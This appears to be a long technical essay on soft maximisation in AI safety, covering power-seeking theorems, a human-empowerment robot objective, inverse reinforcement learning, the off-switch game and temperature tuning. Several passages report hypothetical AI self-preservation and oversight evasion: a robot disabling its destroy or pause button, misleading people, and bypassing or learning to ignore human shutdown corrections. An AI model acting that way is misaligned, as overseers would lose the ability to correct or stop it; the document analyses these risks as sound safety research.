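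The general theorem compares a larger group of outcomes with a smaller one. It applies when the larger group contains n copies of the smaller one, meaning that exchanging outcomes can turn the smaller group into each of n parts of the larger group while leaving the full set of options unchanged. For any utility function, at least n times as many ways of reassigning its values to outcomes make the agent favour the larger group as make it favour the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli call such agents retargetable because changing parameters is enough to redirect them.

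The theorem holds for every rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the options. These rules include softmax, satisficing, taking the best of several uniform random draws, and even minimising utility, as well as quantilising, provided the reference distribution is uniform.

Designers can break the symmetry behind the theorem with a safe default, but a soft maximiser keeps that protection only while the differences in value are small relative to 1/β. Suppose an agent can shut down or take one of two other options, and its default is to shut down 98% of the time and take each of the others 1% of the time. If the same utilities of 10, 5 and 0 are assigned to the three options in any order, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 shuts down at least 80% of the time. A soft maximiser with this default and β = 0.1 also favours shutting down in every order. At β = 1, it favours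 the other options in four of the six orders, as it would with no default.

Another limit of the theorem is that it counts ways of reassigning utilities without measuring how likely training is to produce each one. Developers don't draw goals at random, and Turner and Tadepalli accept that the result isn't worrying if the agent's goals match human interests. The theorem also covers an agent that picks an outcome completely at random, which nobody would describe as wanting power. Such an agent must still be able to bring about the outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that is very soft at every step may be closer to turning the wheel at random and never reach a destination.

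Capability therefore matters more than the choice rule. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, most of the screens a player could reach are outside the first room, so most reward functions over the final screen favour leaving it. DQN, an early deep-learning agent, couldn't explore well enough to find the way out, whatever rewards it was given for items. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores far better. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be easier to redirect by changing the reward, and so to show the tendency more strongly, though they call this speculation.

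Some soft agents have an extra reason to stay switched on, because an entropy bonus rewards them for reaching states with many actions. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or move to the state described earlier, where ten actions all earn nothing and lead back to the same state. At a discount factor of 0.9, staying on is worth 20.7/β more, so the agent switches itself off about once in a billion times, whatever β is. A KL penalty towards a fixed default removes this incentive, so the choice between the two versions of soft maximisation matters for safety.

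### Softly maximising human power

Another response to power-seeking is to make the agent care about people's power. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design a robot that doesn't try to learn what anyone wants. For each goal a person might have, it estimates the probability that they would reach it, allowing for habits and for softmax errors in their choices. If Vᵢ is that probability for goal i, the person's power in bits is

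W = log₂ Σ Vᵢ^ζ, summed over the possible goals, with ζ = 2 in their experiment.

A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. If each option is instead a coin toss between two outcomes, with all four outcomes different, the person has 0 bits, because 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0. So the robot prefers to give people options they can rely on.

The robot gives the most weight to the people with the least power when it combines the power of several people. With the recommended setting, taking away one person's last choice between two options is never worth it, however much this adds to the power of someone who already has at least 1 bit.

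The robot's long-term value for an action, Q(a), is always negative, and its policy follows a power law:

π(a) ∝ (−Q(a))^(−β).

Here the odds between two actions depend on the ratio of their values, whereas in ordinary softmax they depend on the difference. At β = 5, an action worth −1 is 32 times as likely to be chosen as one worth −2, and the same is true of actions worth −10 and −20. Heitzig and Potham chose this form so that the robot's behaviour wouldn't change if some new uncertainty made every goal harder to reach by the same factor.

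They give two reasons for keeping β finite. A softly maximising robot explores, which can improve its model of the world. Their measure of power may also miss subtle but important aspects, which full maximisation could then drive to very bad levels.

In several simple situations, the robot would limit how many options it offers people, because people who choose by softmax make more mistakes when they have more options. The best number is about (exp(βₕ) − 1)/(ζ − 1), where βₕ is the person's inverse temperature. At βₕ = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six. The robot would also make binding commitments, so that people can predict how it will respond to their instructions.

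Some other results are less comforting. The robot would usually leave its pause button working but disable a button that destroys it, since destroying it would permanently end its help. If it thought itself helpful enough, it might disable the pause button too. It might also mislead people about each other's intentions if false beliefs helped them reach more goals.

The experiment put a robot and a person in a small grid world, with a locked door between the person and the goal. The robot learned by trial and error, with β rising from 1 to 5 during training. In all five runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without being told where the person wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour in a very simple setting. Since every run ended with the same β, the experiment doesn't show whether softness contributed.

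*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), by the same researchers, derives most of the formulas from explicit axioms and restates the power law as a softmax policy over long-term human power measured in bits, with probabilities proportional to 2^(βQ). A formal version of the button example leads to much the same conclusion. For most settings, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button on, unless people are too likely to use the buttons or would lose too much without the robot's help. In another example, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the robot asks for one confirmation before it acts. The paper contains no experiments, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find failures in the whole approach.

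At β = 5, an action that seems to add one more bit of human power than another is 32 times as likely to be chosen, and one that seems to add four more bits is about a million times as likely. The policy also has no reference distribution to make unusual actions less likely. If the measure overrates a harmful action by a few bits, the robot will take that action almost every time, just as a maximiser would. Its safety therefore depends mainly on how well the measure captures human power, and very little on the softness of its choices.

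## Can goals be read off behaviour by assuming soft rationality?

A machine meant to serve people could try to learn what they want by watching what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the study of how to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Every IRL method needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how an agent with a given reward would act. The most common models are hard maximisation and two forms of soft maximisation.

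### Why inference needs a model of mistakes

Someone is walking through a town to either the library or the café. At each corner, turning right is worth 1 more than turning left if they want the library, and 1 less if they want the café. An observer who starts with even odds sees two right turns and then a left turn. If people choose perfectly, the right turns rule out the café and the left turn rules out the library, so neither goal fits all three turns.

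A softmax walker with β = 1 makes the better turn 73% of the time. Each right turn multiplies the odds that the walker is heading to the library by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. Two right turns raise the probability from 50% to 88%, and the left turn lowers it to 73%. At β = 3, the same turns would raise it to 99.8% and then lower it to 95%.

Larger mistakes are stronger evidence. If the left turn led away from the library over a long bridge and set a library-goer back by 4 instead of 1, a library-goer would take it only 1.8% of the time. Seeing the walker turn left would then lower the probability that they are heading to the library from 88% to 15%.

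Mistakes also reveal how strong a preference is. Someone who always picks the best of three actions worth 3, 2 and 0 shows only which one is best. A softmax chooser sometimes picks the other two, so an observer can recover the gaps of 1 and 2 by taking the logarithm of the ratio between each action's probability and the next best action's, then dividing by β. For this reason, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes perfectly deterministic experts from its framework.

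### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived a soft model from the data instead of assuming one. They described each trajectory ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as its length or the number of turns, and recorded the average features of the observed behaviour. Many distributions over trajectories have those averages. Their method, maximum-entropy IRL, uses the one with the highest entropy to avoid assuming anything beyond the averages.

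To find it, we maximise the entropy of q subject to two constraints: the features must have the observed averages and the probabilities must add up to one. With multipliers w and λ for the constraints, setting the derivative with respect to q(ξ) to zero gives

−log q(ξ) − 1 + w·φ(ξ) + λ = 0, so q(ξ) = exp(w·φ(ξ)) / Z.

This is a softmax over trajectories in which w·φ(ξ) is the total reward, with β absorbed into the weights w. The observer still has to find w. The log-likelihood of a trajectory is w·φ(ξ) − log Z. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that its gradient is the observed average of the features minus the average that the current weights predict. The likelihood is therefore highest when the two averages match, which is the constraint we started from.

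For example, suppose a cyclist has three routes home, which take 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and averages 25 minutes. In the maximum-entropy distribution with that average, each extra ten minutes multiplies a route's probability by 0.434, so the inferred reward is −0.083 per minute.

This method goes wrong when outcomes depend on chance, for the same reason that conditioning on success made an agent overvalue lottery tickets. In the earlier choice between a sure 4 and a 1% chance of 10, a soft chooser with β = 1 who values the ticket at its average payoff takes it 2% of the time. An observer who weights whole trajectories by the exponential of their reward would have to conclude from this rate that the prize is worth about 2.4 to this person, rather than 10.

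In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues replaced the entropy of trajectories with causal entropy, which adds up the entropy of each action given what came before it. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains that "causal" means actions cannot depend on future events. The resulting policy follows the soft Bellman equation. The two versions agree when each action has only one possible outcome.

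*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares causal-entropy IRL with an economic model in which people maximise value plus random Gumbel shocks, and finds the two nearly equivalent. Pitis notes that economists had derived the soft Bellman equation from this kind of model decades before machine-learning researchers used the equation.

The same survey contrasts both with Bayesian IRL, which keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and treats randomness as error. It usually models the person as following a softmax over values that assume perfect later choices and include no entropy bonus. This difference can reverse the inferred preference. The earlier soft planner with an entropy bonus and β = 1 chose a state with ten worthless actions over a sure reward of 1 in 79% of cases. An observer who used the Bayesian model would conclude that the state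 is worth 1.3 more than the sure reward, when it is worth 1 less.

### Pairwise preferences

The Bradley–Terry model, which developers of language models fit to people's comparisons of two answers, is softmax with two options:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(βr(A)) / (exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

Fitting a reward model to comparisons is therefore IRL for a person who makes one choice between two actions. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the reward gap is log 3, or 1.10, at β = 1. If they also prefer B to C 75% of the time, the model predicts odds of 9 to 1 for A over C, or 90%. (With normally distributed errors the prediction would be 91%.)

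If A wins every comparison with B, the likelihood keeps rising as the reward gap between them grows, so no finite gap fits best. Disagreement between raters causes a different problem. If 60% of raters always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, the fitted reward gap is 0.41, the same as for one hesitant person who chooses A 60% of the time. The gap doesn't depend on whether the minority mildly dislikes A or finds it unacceptable.

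### Separating goals from irrationality

All these methods assume that people try to get what they want but choose noisily. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could learn without that assumption. They use "planner" to mean the process that turns a reward into behaviour, and suppose that the observer knows a person's entire policy but neither the planner nor the reward.

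Any reward then fits any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward and produce that policy. The same behaviour also fits a perfectly greedy person whose reward is 1 for whatever they do and 0 for everything else, or a perfectly anti-greedy person with the opposite reward. Softmax has the same ambiguity, since values Q with inverse temperature β give the same choice probabilities as values −Q with −β.

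Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help identify the reward. A program that describes any compatible planner and reward also produces the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The degenerate explanations add only a few instructions to that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic account of human biases would be longer, and reversing both its planner and its reward gives an equally good fit of nearly the same complexity.

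The argument depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make the true explanation the shortest. This is a weakness in the formal result, but it is little help in practice, since nobody knows how to design such a language without already knowing the answer. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help either, although it resolves some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning.

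Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they err that can't come from behaviour alone. One example is the requirement that β be positive. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Soft rationality is therefore an assumption the observer adds to the data, and the practical problem is how wrong it can be before the inferred goals become useless.

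### Harmless and harmful errors in the model

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors each behavioural model tolerates, assuming unlimited data. The weaker of its two standards requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

Hard maximisation tolerates no error under either standard. Softmax over values that assume perfect later choices meets the weaker standard whenever the person gives every action some probability and takes the best actions most often in each state. An epsilon-greedy chooser meets these conditions, but because it takes all the worse actions equally often, the observer will conclude that those actions are equally good.

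To meet the stronger standard, the person must follow the softmax rule, and only the assumed value of β may be wrong. A wrong β multiplies the whole inferred reward by a constant, which doesn't change the ranking. The person's β must still be the same in every state, so someone who is careful at work and careless at home violates this condition. Under the stronger standard, the causal-entropy model also allows only the temperature to be wrong.

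None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, because of a normally harmless ambiguity in the reward. For any function Φ of the state, we can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. The added terms cancel along a trajectory except for the first, so behaviour stays the same and an observer can't detect the change. But the terms don't cancel this way under a different discount factor, so the same addition can then change behaviour.

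For example, suppose a person with γ = 0.7 can have a reward worth 5 now or one worth 12 in two steps, which is worth 0.49 × 12 = 5.88 to them today. An observer who knows the immediate reward is worth 5 but assumes γ = 0.9 will estimate the later reward at 5.88/0.81 = 7.26. A machine that relied on this estimate would give the person a reward worth 8 instead of the one worth 12, even when both were available immediately.

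These results require an exact match between policies or rankings, so they leave open whether a small error in γ does only a little damage. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, address this question using a distance between two reward functions that is zero only when both rank all policies the same way. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

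Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan reached a similar result in 2022, showing that small, adversarially chosen biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. This can happen in the softmax model because an action's inferred value depends on the logarithm of its probability. If a person takes an action once in 1,000 choices instead of once in a million, their behaviour has hardly changed, but at β = 1 the action's inferred value rises by 6.9.

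They also found a condition under which a better human model guarantees a better reward estimate. The log-likelihood must be strongly concave in the reward parameters, which means that it curves downwards at a rate of at least some c > 0 in every direction. If the observer picks the parameters with the highest expected log-likelihood, the true parameters must score lower by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two. The true parameters also can't score lower by more than the KL divergence of the person's real behaviour from what the model predicts for the true reward. Therefore

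squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × KL(real behaviour ‖ predicted behaviour).

For a choice between two options, the curvature is β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. At β = 1, it is 0.25 when the options are equally likely and about 0.001 when one has a probability of one in 1,000. The guarantee is therefore strongest for close decisions and very weak for actions people almost never take, which may include the most dangerous ones.

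Skalse and Abate object that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition and that Hong and colleagues don't say whether it usually holds. They also point out that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between parameters, which can be small even when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders.

More data doesn't correct a wrong model. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, for rewards that are linear in the features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n observed trajectories, so ten times the data reduces the error itself by about two thirds. The guarantees still hold when the model is wrong, but the estimate then converges to the best-fitting reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that this reward is well defined but may not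 be the agent's own.

### Repairs to the softmax model

Softmax can be corrected for similar options, the problem in the red and blue bus example. Suppose a robot considers ten equally good paths around a table, one on the left and nine almost identical ones on the right. If a person goes left half the time, a robot that assumes ordinary softmax would infer that they value the left path 2.2/β more than each of the others. In 2020, Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed dividing each path's weight by its total similarity to all the paths in the set. The nine paths on the right then count as about one, and the false preference disappears. In a user study, their model also explained people's choices better than ordinary softmax. The designer must still decide which features make two paths similar.

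Repeated mistakes are harder to deal with. Someone wants to exercise but puts it off ten evenings in a row. If staying at home is worth 1 more than exercising under one goal and 1 less under the other, softmax at β = 1 treats the evenings as ten independent choices and gives odds of 22,000 to 1 that the person prefers to stay at home. If the evenings all reflect a single habit, they should count more like one choice, with odds of 2.7 to 1.

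In 2022, Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan proposed a model of this kind, the Boltzmann policy distribution. It applies the exponential weighting to whole policies instead of separate actions, so a person who errs once in a situation becomes more likely to err there again. It predicted human behaviour in a cooperative cooking game about as well as models trained by imitation, with far less human data. But the designer must already know the reward. An observer who doesn't know it must still decide whether a habit is a mistake or a preference, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

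People can also be more precise with some kinds of feedback than with others, and an observer who assumes the same β for all of them can rank options wrongly. Suppose two improvements to a robot's behaviour are each worth 1. A person reveals the value of the first through demonstrations, with β = 0.5, and the value of the second through comparisons, with β = 2, so they choose the better option 62% of the time in the demonstrations and 88% of the time in the comparisons. An observer who assumes β = 1 for both will value the improvements at 0.5 and 2, and will choose the second whenever they conflict. If both kinds of feedback had the same true β, a wrong estimate of it would scale both values equally and leave their ranking unchanged.

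In 2022, Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues tested using a separate β for each type of feedback, in simulations and with human participants. Fitting β to data for each type improved the learned rewards, even when people had systematic biases, while overestimating people's rationality made them much worse. A baseline in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also uses separate values, assuming one shared reward but giving each demonstrator a β fixed in advance according to how suboptimal that demonstrator is said to be.

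### The off-switch game

The assumed level of rationality also affects whether a machine should accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot built to maximise a person's utility but uncertain what that utility is. The robot can act immediately, which gives the person utility U, or switch itself off, which gives 0. It can also announce its plan and wait for the person to allow the action or switch the robot off.

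If the person allows an action of utility U with probability π(U), the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0),

where the averages are over the robot's beliefs about U. A perfectly rational person allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting then replaces every bad outcome with 0 and keeps every good one, so Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could have either sign.

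A softmax person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)) and so sometimes stops a good action or allows a bad one. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. For normal variables, E[U π(U)] = μE[π(U)] + s²E[π′(U)], where π′ is the slope of π. Substituting this into Δ gives

Δ = s² E[π′(U)] − |μ| × (probability of a correction),

where a correction means that the person overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choice follows U. The second is what the robot would lose if the switch were pressed at random. The table shows the result for μ = 1 and β = 1.

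| s | s² E[π′(U)] | probability of a correction | Δ, softmax person | Δ, rational person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.178 | 0.303 | −0.125 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.352 | 0.210 | 0.396 |

With the smaller uncertainty, the robot does better by bypassing the person, although a rational person's decision would have been worth waiting for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. It is more worrying if the robot bypasses the person because it is overconfident. But making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies also leads to worse results, because it will then wait when it should act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows with the number of actions available.

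IRL adds a further risk, because a robot that can't explain why people keep switching it off may attribute their behaviour to noise and lower its estimate of β. As β falls to zero, Δ in the second row of the table falls to −0.5, so a series of justified corrections could lead the robot to ignore the next one.

Softmax is also an optimistic model of human oversight, because it implies that people almost never allow a disaster. At β = 1, it predicts that a person would allow an action with U = −20 about once in 500 million times, but a person who can't see the danger would allow it far more often. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the normal and softmax assumptions typically unrealistic. It extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

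### Measuring goal-directedness

An observer may want to know whether a system is pursuing a goal at all. According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a given utility function, it asks how much better the best-fitting soft policy predicts each action than a uniform guess:

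MEG = the maximum over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a|s) − log(1/n))],

where n is the number of actions, the sum runs over all decisions, and the average is over the system's actual behaviour. The best β is the one at which the soft policy earns the same expected utility as the system. This is the matching condition of maximum-entropy IRL, with utility as the only feature.

In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. With utilities of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the softmax model fits best at β = log 2, where it also predicts 80%. The average log-probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a uniform guess, so MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

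Fitting β makes the measure independent of the scale of utility. If we fixed β at 1, the first mouse would score 0.17, and doubling the utilities would lower its score to −0.12, as if the hypothesis that it wants cheese were worse than no hypothesis.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent's actions more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal area, the score of the optimal policy also fell, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal. But when they used a neural network to search over many utility functions, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the goal area, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better than the one it had been given.

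The measure has the same ambiguities as IRL. β can be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it. If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, just as a greedy planner with a reward for whatever it does can explain any behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals only over chosen variables, such as where the cheese ends up. The score then depends on which variables are chosen, and it can miss a strong goal that concerns others.

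Systematic limitations can also hide a goal. A mouse that wants cheese but always turns left will find it half of the time. The best-fitting β for the cheese goal is then zero, and the mouse scores zero for wanting cheese but the maximum for wanting to be on the left. If it were tested with cheese only on the left, it would get the maximum score for both goals.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the definition on conceptual and technical grounds and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It also finds problems with looking for goals in a system's internal states, and suggests studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. MacDermott and colleagues already concede part of this, since they interpret the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness. On that reading, a high score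 supports a particular hypothesis about a system's goal, but a low score doesn't show that the system has no goal.

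## How should the temperature be chosen?

The axioms behind softmax do not determine β, and they could not do so without also fixing the scale of the rewards. If an agent's values double and β halves, its choices stay the same. This also holds in an MDP, because doubling every reward and halving β doubles every soft value. As Pitis points out, choice data therefore identify only the product of β and the reward scale, and no temperature is right or wrong until someone states that scale.

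Language-model developers can tune just the ratio of the KL penalty coefficient to the task reward coefficient, because the optimal policy depends only on that ratio. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) starts with separate coefficients, then divides by the reward coefficient to leave a single relative penalty. Trying ten values of each coefficient, spaced by the same factor, would give 100 combinations but only 19 different optimal policies.

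### Value against divergence

The divergence from the default doesn't depend on the units of reward, so it is a better guide than the temperature to how hard an agent is optimising. The table shows what the agent with actions worth 3, 2 and 0 gains by departing from a uniform default.

| β | divergence (nats) | expected value | value gained per extra nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.67 | unlimited |
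| 0.5 | 0.15 | 2.30 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 2.64 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 2.87 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 2.99 | 0.2 |
| infinity | 1.10 | 3 | 0 |

The first 0.38 nats of divergence add 0.97 to the expected value, and the last 0.38 nats add only 0.13. Returns diminish for any set of values. When β rises slightly, the expected value rises at a rate equal to the variance of the values under the current policy, and the divergence rises β times as fast. The expected value therefore grows at a rate of 1/β per nat, which falls as β rises.

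### A penalty or a budget

A designer can fix the penalty 1/β, or fix a divergence budget and set β to whatever value uses it up, as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) does. Both methods produce the same family of policies, but they give different results when the rewards change scale. If every reward doubles, the divergence of an agent with a fixed penalty rises from 0.38 to 0.72 nats. An agent with a budget of 0.38 nats keeps its policy, and its β halves. If every reward shrinks to a thousandth, the first agent chooses almost uniformly, while the second still takes the best action 70.5% of the time, even though the actions' rewards now barely differ.

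A budget is the better choice if only the units have changed, but it can be dangerous if the stakes have changed. In a state with one action worth 0 and two worth −100, an agent with β = 1 practically never takes a bad action. With a budget of 0.38 nats in that state, it has to take one 24% of the time, because avoiding them more reliably would take more divergence than the budget allows. Averaging the budget over many states reduces this problem, since the agent can be precise where mistakes are serious and random elsewhere.

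### A target entropy

*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, which extended soft actor-critic in 2018, uses the budget to set the temperature automatically. Its algorithm maximises reward subject to a minimum average entropy, and the temperature is the multiplier on that constraint. After each policy update, the algorithm raises the temperature if entropy is below the target and lowers it if entropy is above. In the three-action example, with a target of 0.71 nats, an agent that starts at β = 5 has an entropy of 0.04 nats, so the algorithm raises the temperature until β falls to 1.

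The adjustment matters because rewards differ between tasks and grow as the policy improves, so a temperature that suits the start of training may be far too low by the end. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses the method for the same reason. Its policies are too complex for their entropy to be computed, so it holds a lower bound on the entropy at the target instead. This can leave the policy more random than the designer asked for.

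With a target entropy, the designer no longer needs to know the reward scale, as *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023) notes for an underwater vehicle, but does need to know how much randomness the task can tolerate. The usual default is −1 nat for each dimension of the action (the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative). This default depends on the units of the action. For an action spread evenly over an interval, −1 nat means an interval 0.37 units wide, so if an engineer measures the same action in units a hundred times smaller, the interval becomes a hundred times narrower.

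An entropy target that is too high forces the agent to make mistakes, and one that is too low can be impossible to reach. If two actions are tied for best, even an infinite β leaves 0.69 nats of entropy, so with a target of 0.2 the temperature keeps falling towards zero. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains a vehicle to follow underwater pipelines, prevents this by keeping the temperature at or above 0.018. This minimum is in units of reward, so the reward scale matters again whenever the temperature reaches it.

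In *Mind Your Entropy*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise two objections to automatic temperature adjustment. First, the critic learns values that include the entropy bonus, so every change of temperature shifts its targets. They fix this with separate critics for reward and entropy. Second, they say the usual method imposes the same entropy in every state, and they replace this constraint with a budget for the discounted entropy of a whole trajectory. This objection is overstated, because the 2018 method constrains only the average entropy and lets it vary between states. If the training states came from the policy's long-run behaviour, the two constraints would coincide, because the average discounted entropy would equal the average entropy per step divided by 1 − γ.

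On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot with 17 action dimensions, they multiplied the default target by a factor ρ. Because the default is negative, a higher ρ means less randomness. The table shows the average return over five runs for their method and DSAC-T, the algorithm they built on.

| ρ | DSAC-T | separate critics and trajectory budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,829 | 11,382 |
| 10 | 11,079 | 12,118 |
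| 20 | 11,455 | 12,542 |
| 30 | 11,182 | 11,747 |

The reported 16% gain compares the paper's method at ρ = 20 with DSAC-T at ρ = 1. When both use ρ = 20, the gain is 9%. The paper also uses ρ = 20 for two robots that fall over easily and ρ = 1 for the other six tasks, so someone still has to tune the "automatic" method to the task. At ρ = 20 the entropy target is −20 nats per dimension, which is the entropy of an action spread evenly over an interval about two billionths of a unit wide. The best setting on this task is therefore close to hard maximisation.

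Zhan and colleagues support their budget by proving that a smaller budget raises an upper bound on the return, but a higher bound doesn't guarantee a higher return. Less entropy never lowers the return of an agent that has already found the optimal soft policy, so the drop in return at ρ = 30 must come from learning.

### Adaptive penalties for language models

The same kind of feedback can hold a KL divergence at a target. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power converters, repeatedly multiplies the penalty 1/β by exp(η × (divergence − target)) and keeps the result between fixed limits. Here η sets the speed of adjustment. In the three-action example at β = 2, with a target of 0.38 nats and η = 1, one step raises the penalty by 40% and lowers β to 1.43. The designer has to know how far the trained model can diverge before the reward model becomes unreliable. If the target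 is too high, the controller will keep the trained model at that divergence even when the only reward left to gain comes from the reward model's errors.

Another option is to vary the penalty between problems. *APO* (2025) trained a model on reasoning problems with images. Without a KL penalty, the model learned faster at first but later got worse, while with the penalty it kept improving and did better on general benchmarks. The method adjusts the penalty to each problem's difficulty to avoid suppressing rare correct answers to hard problems. It estimates difficulty from a group of the model's own answers, which is noisy when the group is small. For example, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing all of eight attempts.

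*SCOPE-RL* (2025) instead adjusts the temperature at which the model generates its training answers. This changes the probability of each answer from what the model would ordinarily give it, which biases the updates. The method uses this bias to steer entropy.

### Annealing

A designer who trusts the objective and wants softness only for learning can lower the temperature over time. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026), the target entropy decreases during training, so the policy becomes less random whatever the reward scale. The designer has to know roughly how fast the agent's estimates will improve because, as with the bandits earlier, cooling too early can make a mistake permanent and cooling too late wastes reward.

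Annealing can also happen unintentionally. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* analyses training in rounds, with a fixed penalty for deviating from the previous round's policy. Renewing the penalty in this way eventually leads to hard maximisation. If the designer wanted permanent softness as protection against a flawed reward, that protection is lost even though the setting in the code stays the same.

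### A price on deliberation

Ortega and colleagues assume that a single number, 1/β, can summarise all the limits on an agent's thinking. This number is the utility the agent gives up for each nat of deliberation. If it is 0.5, then β = 2, and the agent should stop deliberating when the next nat would gain exactly 0.5 units of utility.

Moderate errors in estimating how much reward to subtract per nat do little harm. If the correct amount is 1, the best β is 1 and the three-action agent's net value is 2.25. Setting β to either 0.5 or 2 lowers the net value to 2.16.

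The harder problem is deciding how much value to deduct per nat, because agents use up time and computation rather than nats. We can try this for the earlier search through a million policies with values of x² by deducting 0.001 for each draw. The average value after these deductions peaks at 0.91 when β is about 23, compared with 0.87 at β = 10 and 0.79 at β = 100. Finding that peak requires knowing the deduction per draw and the distribution of values, and an agent that knew both would do better with a fixed acceptance threshold.

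### Estimation from behaviour

If the aim is to predict a person or interpret their choices, β should be estimated from data. An observer who knows the values of the three actions and sees that the person's chosen actions have an average value of 2.87 will estimate β at 2. With 100 choices, the 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 2.6.

β is much harder to estimate for careful people, because they make too few mistakes. Someone with β = 5 has a 51% chance of taking the best action in all 100 choices, and the best-fitting β is then infinite. An observer who used that estimate to infer the person's goals would treat their next mistake as proof of a different preference.

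The observer also has to know the values beforehand. If the true values are all half as large as assumed, the estimated β will be half the true one, but predictions for the same kind of choice will still be right because the product of β and the values is right. The predictions will be wrong when the observer applies the estimate to choices with values on a different scale. A fitted β also describes how often a person errs, which is no reason for a designer to build a machine that errs as often.

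### A limit based on reliability

None of these methods takes into account how wrong the objective might be. A contributor to an online AI alignment forum has proposed doing so by deriving a quantiliser's q from a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on a model's average error on new cases from the same source as its training data. Designers can estimate this bound by testing the learned objective on cases they kept out of training and adding a margin for chance.

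A simplified version shows how it works. Let k be a limit on the average absolute error of the proxy under the reference distribution. The quantiliser's guarantee then limits its average error to k/q. If the proxy values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction q averages 1 − q/2, and the true value is therefore at least

1 − q/2 − k/q.

This guarantee is highest at q = √(2k). With k = 0.02, the designer should set q to 0.2, which guarantees a true value of 0.80. Reducing the error to a hundredth of its size would justify a q a tenth as large. Rescaling the utilities rescales k with them, so q stays the same.

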